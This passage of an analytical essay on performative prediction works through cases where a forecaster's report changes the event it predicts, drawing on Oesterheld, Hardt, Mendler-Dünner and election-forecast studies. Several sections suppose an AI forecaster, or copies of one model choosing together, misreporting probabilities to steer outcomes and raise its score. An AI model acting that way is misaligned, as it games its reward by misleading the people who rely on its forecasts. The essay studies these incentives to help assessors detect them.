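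They then studied events with five possible outcomes, using 1,000 simulated worlds. For each world they drew five probability distributions at random, one for each outcome the forecaster might declare certain. A less confident report produced a mixture of the five, weighted by the probabilities it gave. They searched each world for the best-scoring report, but in 52 worlds the search did not finish within two minutes, which left 948.

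The average misreport, measured as the Euclidean distance between two lists of five probabilities, was 0.100. Moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another produces a distance of about that size. A quarter of the misreports were below 0.042 and a quarter were above 0.138. The average distance between the best report and the accurate one was larger, at 0.152.

The size of the misreport correlated only weakly with the strength of the influence (0.31). It correlated somewhat more strongly with the fixed point's distance from an even spread over the five outcomes (0.41). We would expect this from the ballot example, because the steering term is the influence multiplied by the stake, and the stake is small when no outcome is much more likely than another. Anyone assessing a forecaster therefore needs to know how lopsided the honest forecast is as well as how many people act on it.

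The theoretical upper limits on the misreport were loose here. The limit that uses only the strength of the influence exceeded the actual misreport by 0.40 on average, which makes it almost useless as an estimate. A second limit, which also uses the report's distance from an even spread of probability, exceeded the misreport by 0.064, but a user can apply it only after the forecaster has reported.

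Oesterheld and colleagues describe the set-up as a toy model, and there are reasons not to treat 0.100 as a prediction about real forecasters. No part of their random worlds stays fixed regardless of the report. Declaring one outcome certain produces a random distribution unrelated to the one produced by declaring another certain, so the typical simulated forecaster has far more influence than most real ones. The direction of the influence is random too, so predicting an outcome is no more likely to promote it than to prevent it. The simulations show that large misreports don't require a contrived world, provided that the forecaster has a lot of influence and takes full advantage of it. They don't show how often real forecasters are in that position.

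### Forecasts with no effect

A forecaster whose f is flat over the whole range of reports does best to be honest, whatever its stake in the outcome. If f is flat only around the honest report, a more distant report may still do better. Suppose voters ignore every forecast up to 0.9, but after a forecast of 1 so many opponents believe they have lost that the measure's chance of passing rises from 70% to 85%. The slope of f is zero at 0.7, and no small change in the report helps the forecaster. However, a report of 1 has an expected score of 0.85, compared with 0.79 for the honest report. An observer who tested the forecaster's influence with small changes around 0.7 would find none and would wrongly conclude that it had no reason to misreport.

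### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Some forecasts make the event less likely. For example, when a health agency publishes a higher probability of an outbreak, people may take more precautions. If the slope is -0.25, each one-point increase in the published probability lowers the actual probability by a quarter of a point. The misreport formula still applies, but the negative slope reverses the direction of the misreport.

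If 0.7 is the accurate forecast, the forecaster's best report under the quadratic rule is about 0.667. People then take slightly less care, and the chance of an outbreak rises to about 0.708. If 0.3 is the accurate forecast, the best report is about 0.333. People then take slightly more care, and the chance falls to about 0.292. The forecaster understates the risk in the first case and overstates it in the second, and both distortions make the outcome more predictable. A public health official would welcome the second distortion and strongly object to the first, but the scoring rule rewards both equally.

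The forecaster therefore moves the event in the direction its stake favours, whether a higher forecast makes the event more or less likely. For example, a forecaster who gains if a candidate wins exaggerates the candidate's chance when voters follow forecasts, and understates it when a high forecast would make supporters complacent.

Chan models complacency with an influence function that bends. In this model, which he calls reversion, a confident forecast draws the event's probability towards one half, and the more confident the forecast is, the stronger the pull. For a measure that would have had a 70% chance if nobody had forecast it, the model gives

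f(p) = 0.7 - 0.8(p - 0.5)^2.

The slope is zero at 0.5 and becomes steadily more negative as the report rises above it. Publishing 0.7 would reduce the measure's chance to 0.668, so 0.7 is no longer accurate. The accurate report is about 0.675. Under the quadratic rule, the best report is even lower, at about 0.648, and gives the measure a chance of about 0.683.

Chan finds the same reversal in his simulations. When probabilities drift towards the forecast, the best forecasts of likely events are too high, and under reversion they are too low. He also proves that, for original probabilities other than 0, 0.5 and 1, reporting the original probability is never best under any strictly proper rule in either model. Under drift the original probability is also the fixed point, so an honest report is never the best one in these cases. Under reversion the two differ (see the numbers above), so a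 forecaster who doesn't report the original probability might only be trying to be accurate.

If people react sharply enough to a forecast, the forecaster can be left with no honest option. In the stylised Covid-19 example, policy makers impose distancing whenever the forecast exceeds one half, so no report is accurate. Boeken and colleagues note that people sometimes call this the prophet's dilemma. A forecaster scored by the quadratic rule would still prefer to report 0.5. If it reports exactly 0.5, policy makers do nothing, infections follow for certain, and it scores 0.75. If it reports 0.51, policy makers act, the infections don't occur, and it scores about 0.74. The forecaster therefore has a reason to let the epidemic happen, even though doing so raises its score by only about 0.01.

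### Believed and actual influence

A forecaster can be wrong about its own influence, so the influence function it believes in can differ from the one voters actually follow. The forecaster chooses its report based on the slope it believes in, but the effect of that report depends on the actual slope. Oesterheld and colleagues define f as the forecaster's beliefs and assume that the person who sets the scoring rule doesn't know f.

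If the forecaster is right that a report of 0.7 would be accurate, the two can differ in the ballot example as follows.

| Influence the forecaster believes it has | Actual influence | Report | Measure's actual chance | Actual expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.799 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.768 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.725 | 0.7075 | 0.793 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.790 |

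The forecaster in the second row is trying to get the measure passed, but its report doesn't affect the vote and only worsens its score. It is still steering, and anyone who wants to know what it would do with a larger audience should worry about it. An observer who looked only at the vote might dismiss the danger.

A forecaster that makes the opposite error influences the outcome without trying to. Suppose it thinks nobody reads its reports, and a flawed poll leads it to believe that the measure has a 90% chance. It reports 0.9 in good faith. If its actual influence is 0.3, the measure's chance rises from 70% to 76%, a larger shift than any forecaster in the table caused on purpose. How much a forecaster affects events is therefore a separate question from whether it is trying to affect them.

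Oesterheld and colleagues point out that, for an AI system in training, f could also stand for the real distribution that training outcomes come from. On that reading, the actual influence during training determines which reports earn the most reward, whatever the system believes about its effect on the world.

A forecaster won't necessarily discover its mistake about its influence. The one in the second row could, because it expects its measures to pass 74.5% of the time and they pass only 70%. The one in the last row could not, because it always reports 0.7 and 70% of its measures pass, which would happen under any slope. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that, in general, the data a model produces after settling at a stable point don't show how any other model would have performed.

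### Estimating the influence from outside

An outside observer who estimates the influence by comparing past reports with past results can badly overestimate it. If an accurate forecaster has no influence, 90% of the measures it puts at 0.9 still pass, as do 30% of those it puts at 0.3. The pass rate rises one for one with the reports, as it would if a were 1, but this happens because both follow public opinion.

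Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study whether existing data can reveal how a machine-learning model's predictions affect outcomes. A model usually computes its prediction from the known facts of a case by a fixed formula, and those facts also affect the outcome directly. Two cases with the same facts then always receive the same prediction, so the data don't show what a different prediction would have done. They show that the problem is unsolvable in general, but that existing data can reveal the effect when the predictions contain some randomness, when the deployed model has more adjustable parameters than it needs, or when it issues only a limited set of distinct predictions. In all three situations, someone must have recorded the predictions along with the outcomes, which the researchers say would require changes in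 how people usually collect data.

Randomization is the easiest of these methods to apply to the ballot measure. Suppose the publisher tosses a coin for each of many similar towns and either adds 0.05 to the forecast or subtracts 0.05 from it. The two groups of towns then differ only by chance, except that one group reads forecasts shifted 0.1 higher relative to the other's. If the influence is 0.2, the measure should pass 2 percentage points more often in that group. Detecting this difference at two standard errors would take about 4,200 towns in each group. Comparing vote shares instead of counting wins and losses would probably take fewer towns, but few publishers would agree to falsify thousands of forecasts.

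In most cases the observer will have to reason from the setting instead, starting with whether anyone has time to respond to the report. Boeken and colleagues cite a group of Covid-19 forecasters who, in 2021, predicted only a short time ahead because they expected new public health measures to have little effect on the numbers within that period.

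## The forecaster's share of attention

So far, voters have had only one ballot forecast to read. Most real forecasters have rivals, and as early as 1928 Morgenstern distinguished the effect of a monopoly forecast from that of several competing ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount this and give the modern example of a traffic service with millions of users. If a competitor takes some of those drivers, the first service's predictions have less effect on the roads, and the prediction that serves it best may change. The third thing to find out about a forecaster is therefore its *share of attention*, w, the weight of its report in the combined forecast that people act on.

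### A weighted average of reports

Oesterheld and colleagues set out a simple model in an appendix. Several forecasters report at the same time. People act on the weighted average of the reports,

m = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + ... + w_N p_N,

where the weights add up to 1, and the event then has probability f(m). Each forecaster earns a score for its own report. The model is meant as a simplified prediction market, in which a trader's weight is its fraction of the money in the market. The same arithmetic applies to voters who read several forecasts, or to a website that averages them.

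Suppose a forecaster with share w takes the other reports as given. If it raises its own report by 0.1, the average rises by 0.1w and the event's probability rises by 0.1wa. It is in the same position as a sole forecaster with influence wa, so the formula for the misreport gains a factor of w:

p - f(m) = w f'(m)g(p)/g'(p).

Their Theorem 11 bounds each forecaster's misreport at a Nash equilibrium, where no forecaster can raise its expected score by changing only its own report. The misreport is at most w times the limit for a sole forecaster, or at most wa/2 under the quadratic rule. The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows f. Oesterheld and colleagues don't investigate whether an equilibrium exists in general, and they leave open what happens when forecasters report repeatedly.

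The ballot example does have an equilibrium. With N equal forecasters, each scored by the quadratic rule, every one of them reports

0.7 + 0.2a/(N(1 - a) - a),

as long as the answer doesn't exceed 1. The table uses an influence of 0.3 and adds a case with unequal shares.

| Forecasters | Reports | Average report | Measure's chance | Gap between average and chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.745 | 0.105 |
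| Two, equal | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.716 | 0.038 |
| Ten, equal | 0.709 | 0.709 | 0.703 | 0.006 |
| One hundred, equal | 0.7009 | 0.7009 | 0.7003 | 0.0006 |
| One with half the attention, fifty with 1% each | 0.745 and 0.709 | 0.727 | 0.708 | 0.019 |

A single rival cuts the misreport by almost two thirds, and nine rivals make it small enough that few readers would care. The ten forecasters still report slightly more than they would if each could count on the others to be honest. If nine of them reported 0.7, the tenth would report 0.706. The remaining 0.003 comes from their responses to one another, because each forecaster's exaggeration slightly raises the measure's chance, and with it the accurate report for the others.

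In the last row, the fifty small forecasters are accurate to within 0.001, but the large one raises the average to 0.727, which is 0.019 too high. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the combined forecast can be worse than those of small participants. A reader could do better by ignoring the average and consulting one of the fifty. If every reader did that, the weights would change and the model would no longer describe what people act on. The average is guaranteed to be accurate only if every share is small, because then all the reports are close to the event's probability.

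For someone judging a forecaster, then, the number of rivals matters less than the size of the largest share.

### Copies of one model

The ten equal forecasters would all do better if they agreed to report 0.85. Each would then expect a score of 0.799, compared with 0.791 when they act independently. But the agreement would be hard to keep for the same reason cartels break down, which is that each member gains by cheating if the others don't. A forecaster that trusted the other nine to report 0.85 would do best to report about 0.749 itself, for an expected score of 0.809. The others would already have made the measure more likely to pass by reporting less accurately, and it could benefit from the more predictable vote without giving up the same accuracy.

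Ten copies of one AI model may not need an agreement. If they choose together, so that they all report the same number, no copy can report 0.749 while the rest stay at 0.85. They choose between ten reports of 0.7 and ten reports of some other number, which is the same choice a sole forecaster faces, and the best common report is 0.85. When measuring w, these copies therefore count as one forecaster with all the attention.

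Copies can give identical reports without choosing together. If each of ten copies treated the other nine reports as fixed, all ten would report 0.709, just as ten unrelated forecasters would. Copies act as one if each takes into account that the others will decide as it does, or if a developer picks their common answer based on the score they will all earn. An assessor who doesn't know how the copies decide can calculate the misreport both ways, but the results differ by a factor of about 17.

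Shared mistakes add up whether or not the copies coordinate. Suppose that each of ten independent forecasters, all trying to be accurate, is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. Their errors largely cancel, so the average is typically off by about 0.06, which moves the measure's chance by about 0.02. If ten copies are misled by the same flawed poll, they all err by 0.2 in the same direction, so the average is off by 0.2 and the measure's chance moves by 0.06.

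When many people consult the same AI model about the same vote, its share is therefore the total fraction of attention its answers receive. If 40% of voters get their forecast from the model, through any app or newspaper, w is 0.4, even though each conversation reaches only one voter. Two newspapers whose forecasts come from the same model count as one forecaster, even if they appear to compete.

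People also ask about events that concern only themselves, such as whether they will pass an exam. Nobody else needs to read that forecast, and the person asking may consult no other source. If so, the model has nearly all the attention that matters for this event, however small its share of the public's attention. Its influence also depends on how much the forecast changes the person's effort, which could be a great deal or not at all.

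A model that answers many such questions can have a noticeable total effect even if each answer has very little. With a million questions like the ballot measure, each with an honest forecast of 0.7 and a value of 0.01 for share times influence, steering changes each event's probability by only 0.00002. That changes about 20 outcomes and earns the model about 4 points of score in total. With a tenth as many questions and ten times the influence, steering changes about 250 outcomes, because the shift in each event's probability depends on the square of the influence. A few questions that many people rely on can therefore matter more than a very large number that people hardly rely on.

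Rounding doesn't remove this effect. If the model can state only whole percentages, a misreport of 0.002 still changes the answer on about one question in five, when the honest forecast is close enough to a rounding boundary. Each of these changes is a full percentage point, so over many questions with varied honest forecasts, the average change is the same as without rounding.

The outcomes changed by steering do not necessarily favour any one cause. Under the quadratic rule, the model makes likely events more likely and unlikely ones less likely, so some measures gain and others lose. An error shared across answers can have a larger and more one-sided effect. If all the million answers were 0.05 too high by mistake, about 500 more of the events would happen, whereas steering changes 20 outcomes. When influence on each question is weak, the model's shared biases are a bigger concern than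 its incentive to steer.

### Performative power

The weighted-average model takes w and a as known. To measure them in practice, an investigator needs a quantity that an experiment can estimate. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes one for firms that run algorithms, such as video platforms. A firm's *performative power* is the most it could change people's behaviour, on average, by choosing a different action from those available to it. To calculate it, the investigator first decides which people, behaviour and actions to consider. For each action, the investigator then calculates the average difference between what each person does now and what that person would do if the firm took the action. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages.

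A forecaster's performative power depends on its influence, which is the effect per unit of report, and on how far it can move its report. In the ballot example, this power is the largest change the forecaster can make to the measure's chance of passing. If a sole forecaster with an influence of 0.3 now reports 0.7 and could publish any number, it can change the chance most by reporting 0, which lowers it by 0.21, so its power is 0.21. If its editor would stop it from moving its report more than 0.05 either way, its power is 0.015. A forecaster with a tenth of the attention has a tenth of the power in each case.

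An investigator can estimate this without defining a market or knowing the firm's goals. The definition takes the maximum effect over all available actions, so the effect of any one action gives a lower bound.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little by steering. A firm that ignores its influence and fits its predictions to existing data loses at most 4LP in expected score, where P is its power and L is the most its score can change per unit change in people's behaviour. For a forecaster with a tenth of the attention in the ballot example, P is 0.021 and L is 1, so this limit is 0.084. The forecaster gains about 0.00004 by steering when the others are honest. The result can reassure an assessor when P is close to zero, but the assessor can infer little from a moderate P about how much a forecaster would gain by steering.

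They also study competition among many firms with the same objective. If people divide themselves evenly and at random among the firms, each firm's power shrinks as the number of firms grows. The market approaches a state in which every firm's predictions are the best available for the data they jointly produce. If the firms collude, they have the combined power of a monopoly and choose what a monopolist would. Hardt and colleagues mention common ownership as one way this could happen. The collusion result is the closest in their work to the case of copies that choose together.

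In another of their models, two competing firms are enough to reduce each firm's power to zero. People want a favourable classification, as when a video maker wants a platform to recommend a channel, and they go to whichever firm asks less of them, so a firm that asks more than its rival loses everyone. This probably doesn't carry over to forecasts, because people have to notice that a forecaster is misleading them before they can leave it, and small misreports take a very long record to detect.

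Personalisation works in the other direction, because in the same family of models a firm has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person. A newspaper must print one probability for all its readers, but an AI model that talks to voters separately could give supporters and opponents different numbers and influence both groups in ways that no single number could. The numbers that influenced them most would also be inaccurate, which would lower the model's score.

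### Search results and clicks

Hardt and colleagues suggest using existing research on display positions to put a lower bound on performative power. If a study shows how many clicks an item loses when a platform moves it from the first slot to the second, the platform could cause at least that much change by making the swap for everyone. Generalizing from one viewer to everyone assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what another does. That assumption is reasonable for advertisements but not for a bank run, in which depositors respond to each other's withdrawals.

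Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran such an experiment in *An engine not a camera*. They built a browser extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them, choosing at random for each search whether to leave the page alone, swap two results or hide some advertisements and shopping boxes. The extension added a delay of about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers kept 45,625 of these after removing each person's first four days and the pages that the extension could not read reliably. Almost 99% of the clicks were on Google.

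The result Google ranked first received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it appeared second. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. In every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks, although Google's own first choice received more there than the alternatives did. In the 3% of searches that brought up a shopping box, demoting the first result and surrounding it with advertisements and boxes reduced its clicks by 66%.

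The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted directly, so they don't represent all users. However, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the European Commission reported an effect of similar size in the United Kingdom for a drop of two places.

This experiment measures how strongly a search engine can redirect readers' attention, but not whether the events they read about become more likely. If we treated clicks as weights, w would drop from 0.43 to 0.24 for a ballot forecast that fell from first to second place. With an influence of 0.3, the limit on the forecaster's misreport under the quadratic rule would drop from about 0.065 to 0.036. These numbers are only illustrative, because readers can click on a forecast without believing it. They do suggest that a forecaster's share may depend heavily on a search company that makes no forecasts itself.

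### Election forecasts and turnout

Evidence that forecasts change what people do is harder to get. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) studied forecasts that give a candidate's probability of winning, which became prominent in American news coverage before the 2016 presidential election. They first looked at beliefs, showing 4,151 members of a survey panel a made-up Senate race with the favoured candidate's expected vote share, the equivalent probability of winning, or both.

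Respondents thought the race was more lopsided when they saw a candidate's chance of winning instead of her expected vote share. Those who read that she would get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5% on average. Those who read that she had an 87% chance of winning, based on the same polls, expected her to get 64.6%. They were also more certain who would win, by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 93% of respondents in every group said they would vote, so the survey provided little evidence about turnout.

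To study behaviour, they then had 1,171 people play a voting game for five rounds. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting cost $1, and a player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, players saw a vote-share forecast and a probability of winning, which the researchers chose at random within limits. When the probability was 20 points from even odds, players voted 3.4 percentage points less often, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 5.1. At 40 points from even odds, the drop was 6.9 points. The vote-share forecast had no detectable effect.

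The game thus measures a change in behaviour and the survey measures only beliefs, but neither measures an influence on who wins. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that the effect differed between teams that were ahead and teams that were behind. If both sides in an election stay at home in equal proportion, turnout falls but the result stays the same. Their argument that forecasts could have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 depends instead on the websites that published them having mostly left-leaning audiences, and on the survey effect being stronger for a candidate in the lead. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"*, they concede that their work can't definitively show whether forecasts were decisive.

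The study met sharp criticism, which the statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed in a blog post, *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). According to Gelman, the forecaster Nate Silver objected that the experiment found people underconfident when they saw probabilities, which would contradict its main hypothesis. Gelman wrote that he couldn't see where Silver got this, but the survey does contain such a result. People who had just read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning put her chance at 69.9% on average. But the same people greatly overestimated her share of the vote. Whether forecasts discourage voting depends on which of these two beliefs people act on, and the survey doesn't show which.

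The researcher Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar studies with Lucy Shen, accepted that probabilities make races look more lopsided but doubted the effect on turnout. He and Shen pooled four studies with 854 respondents and found no significant difference in voting intentions (p = 0.13) between people who saw a probability and people who saw a margin. The other side replied that nearly everyone says they will vote when saying so has no consequences, which is why players in the game had to pay to vote. Gelman considered Urminsky and Shen's null result too noisy to be informative. Their studies also compared two kinds of forecast with each other, so they would miss any effect that both kinds share.

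Urminsky's other, better argument is that forecasts affect beliefs most in races where those beliefs are least likely to change the result. In a close race, the two kinds of forecast give people similar impressions, so few would stay at home because they misjudged the race. In a lopsided race, people misjudge it more, but many voters would have to stay at home to change the winner. Gelman himself ended up unsure whether a forecast could swing an election.

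Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories in which turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. An exit poll removes nearly all doubt about the winner, so its effect is probably larger than that of an ordinary forecast. They also cite field experiments in which researchers told American voters that a race was close. Telephone calls raised turnout among those who answered, while postcards had no detectable effect. Nobody knows how many people read the postcards, so the null result could mean that the message had no influence or that people didn't read it.

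On election night in November 2018, an error in how the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight handled partial vote counts led its live forecast to briefly give Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50% for the Republicans, and yields on US government bonds rose by 2 to 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Financial experts said that little else was happening at that hour to explain the bond movement. But some traders may have been reacting to the same partial counts rather than the forecast. At most, the episode shows that a forecast can move prices. It provides almost no evidence about whether a forecast can affect an election, because officials were already counting votes.

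We would need to know which voters stay home to convert the turnout effect into a value for a. Suppose polls put support for the ballot measure at 52% with a standard error of 4 points, which gives it about a 69% chance of passing, and 60% of each side would normally vote. Suppose also that a forecast of 0.7, which is 20 points above even odds, reached every supporter and no opponents. If supporters reacted as the players did in the game, their turnout would fall to 56.6%, the measure's expected share to about 50.5%, and its chance of passing to 55%. That corresponds to an influence of about -0.7. The influence would be about -0.06 if only one supporter in ten saw the forecast, and zero if everyone on both sides saw it and reacted equally.

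A negative influence would reverse the misreport in the ballot example, so the forecaster would understate the measure's chance. None of these studies directly estimates *a* for a real vote. To estimate it, an assessor would have to find out how many people read the forecast and which side they support.

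## Stakes outside the score

A forecaster may care about a result for reasons unrelated to her score. Suppose the ballot measure would fund a tram line, which would add $2,000 to the value of a shop she owns on the route. Her *outside stake*, v, is what she gains or loses, apart from her score, if the event occurs. We express v in points. If each point pays her $100, v is 20.

### The misreport with an outside stake

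The forecaster now wants the highest expected value of S(p, y) + v·y. Once her report has had its effect, that is

S(p, f(p)) + v f(p).

The new term adds f'(p)v to the derivative, so the outside stake simply joins the score's own stake in the steering term. Setting the derivative to zero, with a constant slope a, gives

p - f(p) = a(g(p) + v)/g'(p).

An outside stake of v has exactly the same effect as a bonus of v for passing written into the scoring rule. Neither changes the best report of a forecaster that can't influence the outcome. An assessor can find the bonus by reading the rule, but to find v she has to ask what the forecaster owns, who employs it and which side it supports. AI models can have outside stakes too. If a model forecasts whether a project will succeed, and its training also rewards it when projects succeed, that reward works as a positive v.

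For the ballot measure under the quadratic rule, the best report is

p = 0.7 + a(0.2 + v/2)/(1 - 2a),

as long as the answer lies between 0 and 1.

| Influence a | Outside stake v | Best report | Measure's chance after that report | Misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.725 | 0.7025 | 0.0225 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.7875 | 0.709 | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | -0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.1 | -1 | 0.6625 | 0.696 | -0.034 |
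| 0.01 | 0 | 0.702 | 0.700 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.804 | 0.701 | 0.103 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.800 | 0.7001 | 0.100 |

In the third row, the forecaster loses 0.4 outside the score if the measure passes. At a report of 0.7, her score is 0.4 higher if it passes than if it fails, so the two stakes happen to cancel and she reports honestly. If the only accurate report were 0.8, the same outside stake would leave her better off on net if the measure passed, and her best report would be 0.8125. An honest report therefore doesn't show that a forecaster has no outside stake.

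In the last two rows, the forecaster has very little influence but misreports by a large amount. The misreport depends on the product of influence and stake, so a forecaster whose report barely affects the vote can still have reason to mislead her readers by 10 percentage points. This can happen even when she has many rivals, because a large enough v makes up for a small share of attention.

When a forecaster has a large outside stake in a vote but little influence over it, her forecast can mislead readers but hardly changes the result. With an influence of 0.01, no report can raise the measure's chance of passing above 0.703, however much she stands to gain. Yet once v exceeds about 58, she reports that the measure is certain to pass, even though it fails about three times in ten.

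The shopkeeper's profit from misreporting is also small. Reporting 0.804 instead of 0.7 lowers her expected payment for accuracy by about $1.02 and raises the expected value of her shop by about $2.08, so she misleads everyone by 10 points for a net gain of about $1.06. Even a mild dislike of lying, or a slight worry about being caught, would keep her honest. A property company with a thousand times as much at stake, and a thousand times the payment for accuracy, would gain about $1,060 from the same misreport.

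A misreport of this size would show up over about 80 similar measures, but the shop is on only one tram route. Outside stakes usually differ from question to question, so a forecaster may exaggerate one measure's chance, understate another's and report the rest honestly, and its overall record could still look fine.

The organiser can reduce v by paying more for accuracy, because v measures the outside gain relative to the score. At $1,000 a point, the shopkeeper's v falls from 20 to 2 and her best report falls to 0.712. A larger payment doesn't remove the score's own incentive to steer the outcome, because it raises the value of accuracy and predictability in the same proportion.

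### Hedging

So far the forecaster has valued every dollar equally. Most people are risk-averse, which means an extra dollar is worth less to them when they are richer. A risk-averse forecaster may misreport even if nobody reads its forecast, because the report can serve as insurance.

Let q be its belief, which the report doesn't affect, and suppose that it receives its quadratic score in money. Let u'(1) be the value to it of an extra dollar if the measure passes, and u'(0) the value if the measure fails. These are its marginal utilities. A small increase d in the report adds 2(1 - p)d to the score if the measure passes and subtracts 2pd if it fails. At the best report the expected benefit and the expected cost are equal:

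q · 2(1 - p) · u'(1) = (1 - q) · 2p · u'(0).

Rearranging gives

p/(1 - p) = [q/(1 - q)] · [u'(1)/u'(0)].

The forecaster reports its true odds multiplied by the relative value of a dollar in the two outcomes. Suppose the tram line would double the shopkeeper's wealth, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she has twice as much money. If she gives the tram line a probability of 0.7, her true odds are 7 to 3, and she reports odds of 7 to 6, a probability of about 0.54. She accepts a lower score in the outcome where she is richer in exchange for a higher score in the other. If the tram line would instead halve her wealth, she would report odds of 14 to 3, a probability of about 0.82.

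The score can create the same problem by itself, because any report other than 0.5 pays more in one outcome than in the other. For example, suppose a forecaster has no money apart from the score and values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to its wealth. If its belief is 0.7, it does best to report about 0.62. If the payment is tiny compared with the rest of its wealth, an extra dollar is worth almost the same to it in both outcomes, so its best report is almost honest.

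Kadane and Winkler (1988) worked out these effects in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* for three ways of finding out an expert's probability: lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. If the expert values every dollar equally, all three give the true probability. Otherwise, lotteries still do if the expert has no other stake in the event, which Kadane and Winkler call the no-stakes condition. A lottery with one prize can only be won or lost, so the expert prefers whichever option gives the better chance of winning. If the event also changes the expert's wealth, the prize is worth more in one outcome than in the other, and the lottery no longer gives the true probability. Scoring rules can distort the answer even under the no-stakes condition, although the distortion disappears as the payments shrink towards zero.

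Paying more for accuracy weakens the influence of an outside stake, but it also makes the score a bigger gamble, which gives a risk-averse forecaster more reason to hedge. In *Eliciting beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2013) used theory and an experiment to study larger payments, financial stakes in the event and opportunities to hedge through a separate action. Their theory covers all proper scoring rules and all risk-averse forecasters, and they describe the resulting distortions as complex.

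Hedging protects a forecaster against an outcome she dislikes and isn't meant to change that outcome. The shopkeeper wants the measure to pass, but she reports 0.54 only so that she will have some money if it fails. She would report the same number if the votes had already been cast. If voters read her forecast and follow it, hedging makes the measure less likely to pass. With an influence of 0.1, her report of 0.54 lowers its chance to about 0.68.

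An assessor can often tell hedging from steering by the direction of the misreport. When voters follow forecasts, someone who gains if the measure passes overstates its chance to steer the vote and understates it to hedge against its failure. The two motives can also partly cancel, which makes an accurate report hard to interpret. A better test is to ask for a forecast that will stay sealed until the polls close, because this removes the reason to steer but not the reason to hedge.

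### Rank and reputation

Forecasting tournaments add a different outside stake, because winners gain prizes and a reputation. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that trying to finish near the top differs from trying to be accurate. If everyone reports what they believe and the likely outcomes happen, contestants end up with similar scores. A contestant who overstates the probability of an unlikely outcome will usually do badly, but she may win if it happens. Prizes for the top few therefore reward variable scores, which pushes reports in the opposite direction from risk aversion.

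Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions and about 30 contestants, in which one forecaster knew the true distribution behind every answer. It finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when it reported honestly. Distorting its answer to one question raised that rate to 16.2%, and distorting two answers raised the rate to 17.3%. With about ten questions, the benefit of distorting a single answer was much smaller.

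Sempere and Lawsen also simulated a tournament of ten yes-or-no questions 10,000 times. The forecasters most likely to finish in the top five were skilled ones who changed their answer closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Honest skilled forecasters did worse than all three other groups, including the unskilled one. These results depend on how many contestants of each type were in the simulation, so the exact ranking may not hold in real tournaments. Gambling should still help whenever there are few questions and few prizes.

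Caring about rank can also reverse which outcome a contestant hopes for. Suppose she reports a 0.6 probability that the measure will pass, and the leader reports 0.9. Her own score is 0.84 if it passes and 0.64 if it fails, so if she cares only about her score, she wants it to pass. But she falls 0.15 further behind the leader if it passes and gains 0.45 on the leader if it fails, so if she cares about catching the leader, she wants it to fail.

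She also benefits from the leader's mistakes, so she has a reason to keep useful information to herself. A top-ten forecaster on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she had been commenting less for this reason, especially in tournaments with cash prizes.

Reputation is harder to measure. Good Judgment recruits "Superforecasters" from the top 2% of forecasters on its public site, and the title can help a career. Organisers can change the prize money but have little control over what the title is worth elsewhere. Forecasters can also enter several competitions and publicise only their best results, which makes risky forecasts safer for their reputations.

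Some forecasters care more about their score under one outcome than under the other. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked user of the platform CSET-Foretell on whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. He wrote that a yes would earn him a lot of points, while a no would probably come years later, when he wouldn't care about his forecasts. The hedging formula applies here too, with the value of a point in each outcome replacing the value of a dollar. If points from a no are worth half as much to him, he should report 0.82 when he believes the probability of a yes is 0.7. If they are worth nothing, he should report 1 unless he is sure that the answer is no.

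A scoring system can contain the same imbalance by accident. According to Sempere and Lawsen, Good Judgment Open averaged a forecaster's quadratic score over the time a question was actually open. This averaging made the overall score improper, even though the quadratic rule itself is proper. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an event happens after two weeks, and that otherwise the question closes with a no after a year. The forecast for those two weeks determines the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't. This multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by 26, so the best forecast to report is about 74%.

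### Changing the event by other means

A forecaster with an outside stake may have better ways to get what it wants than changing its forecast. The shopkeeper could campaign for the tram line. If campaigning raises the measure's chance by δ after she has reported p, it is worth

δ(g(p) + v)

to her, and she should do it if that exceeds the cost. The influence of her report doesn't appear in this expression. She can campaign even if nobody reads her forecasts, so neither a small audience nor a large number of rivals limits what she can do.

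Once she has reported 0.7, raising the measure's chance of passing by 5 percentage points is worth $2 to her through the score and $100 through the shop. She would have campaigned even without a scoring rule. The score matters more when it pays a lot and the forecaster has no other interest in the event.

If she plans her campaign before reporting, her best report accounts for it. She reports 0.75 and the measure has a 75% chance of passing, so her forecast is accurate. Comparing her reports with results would never reveal that she had changed the results.

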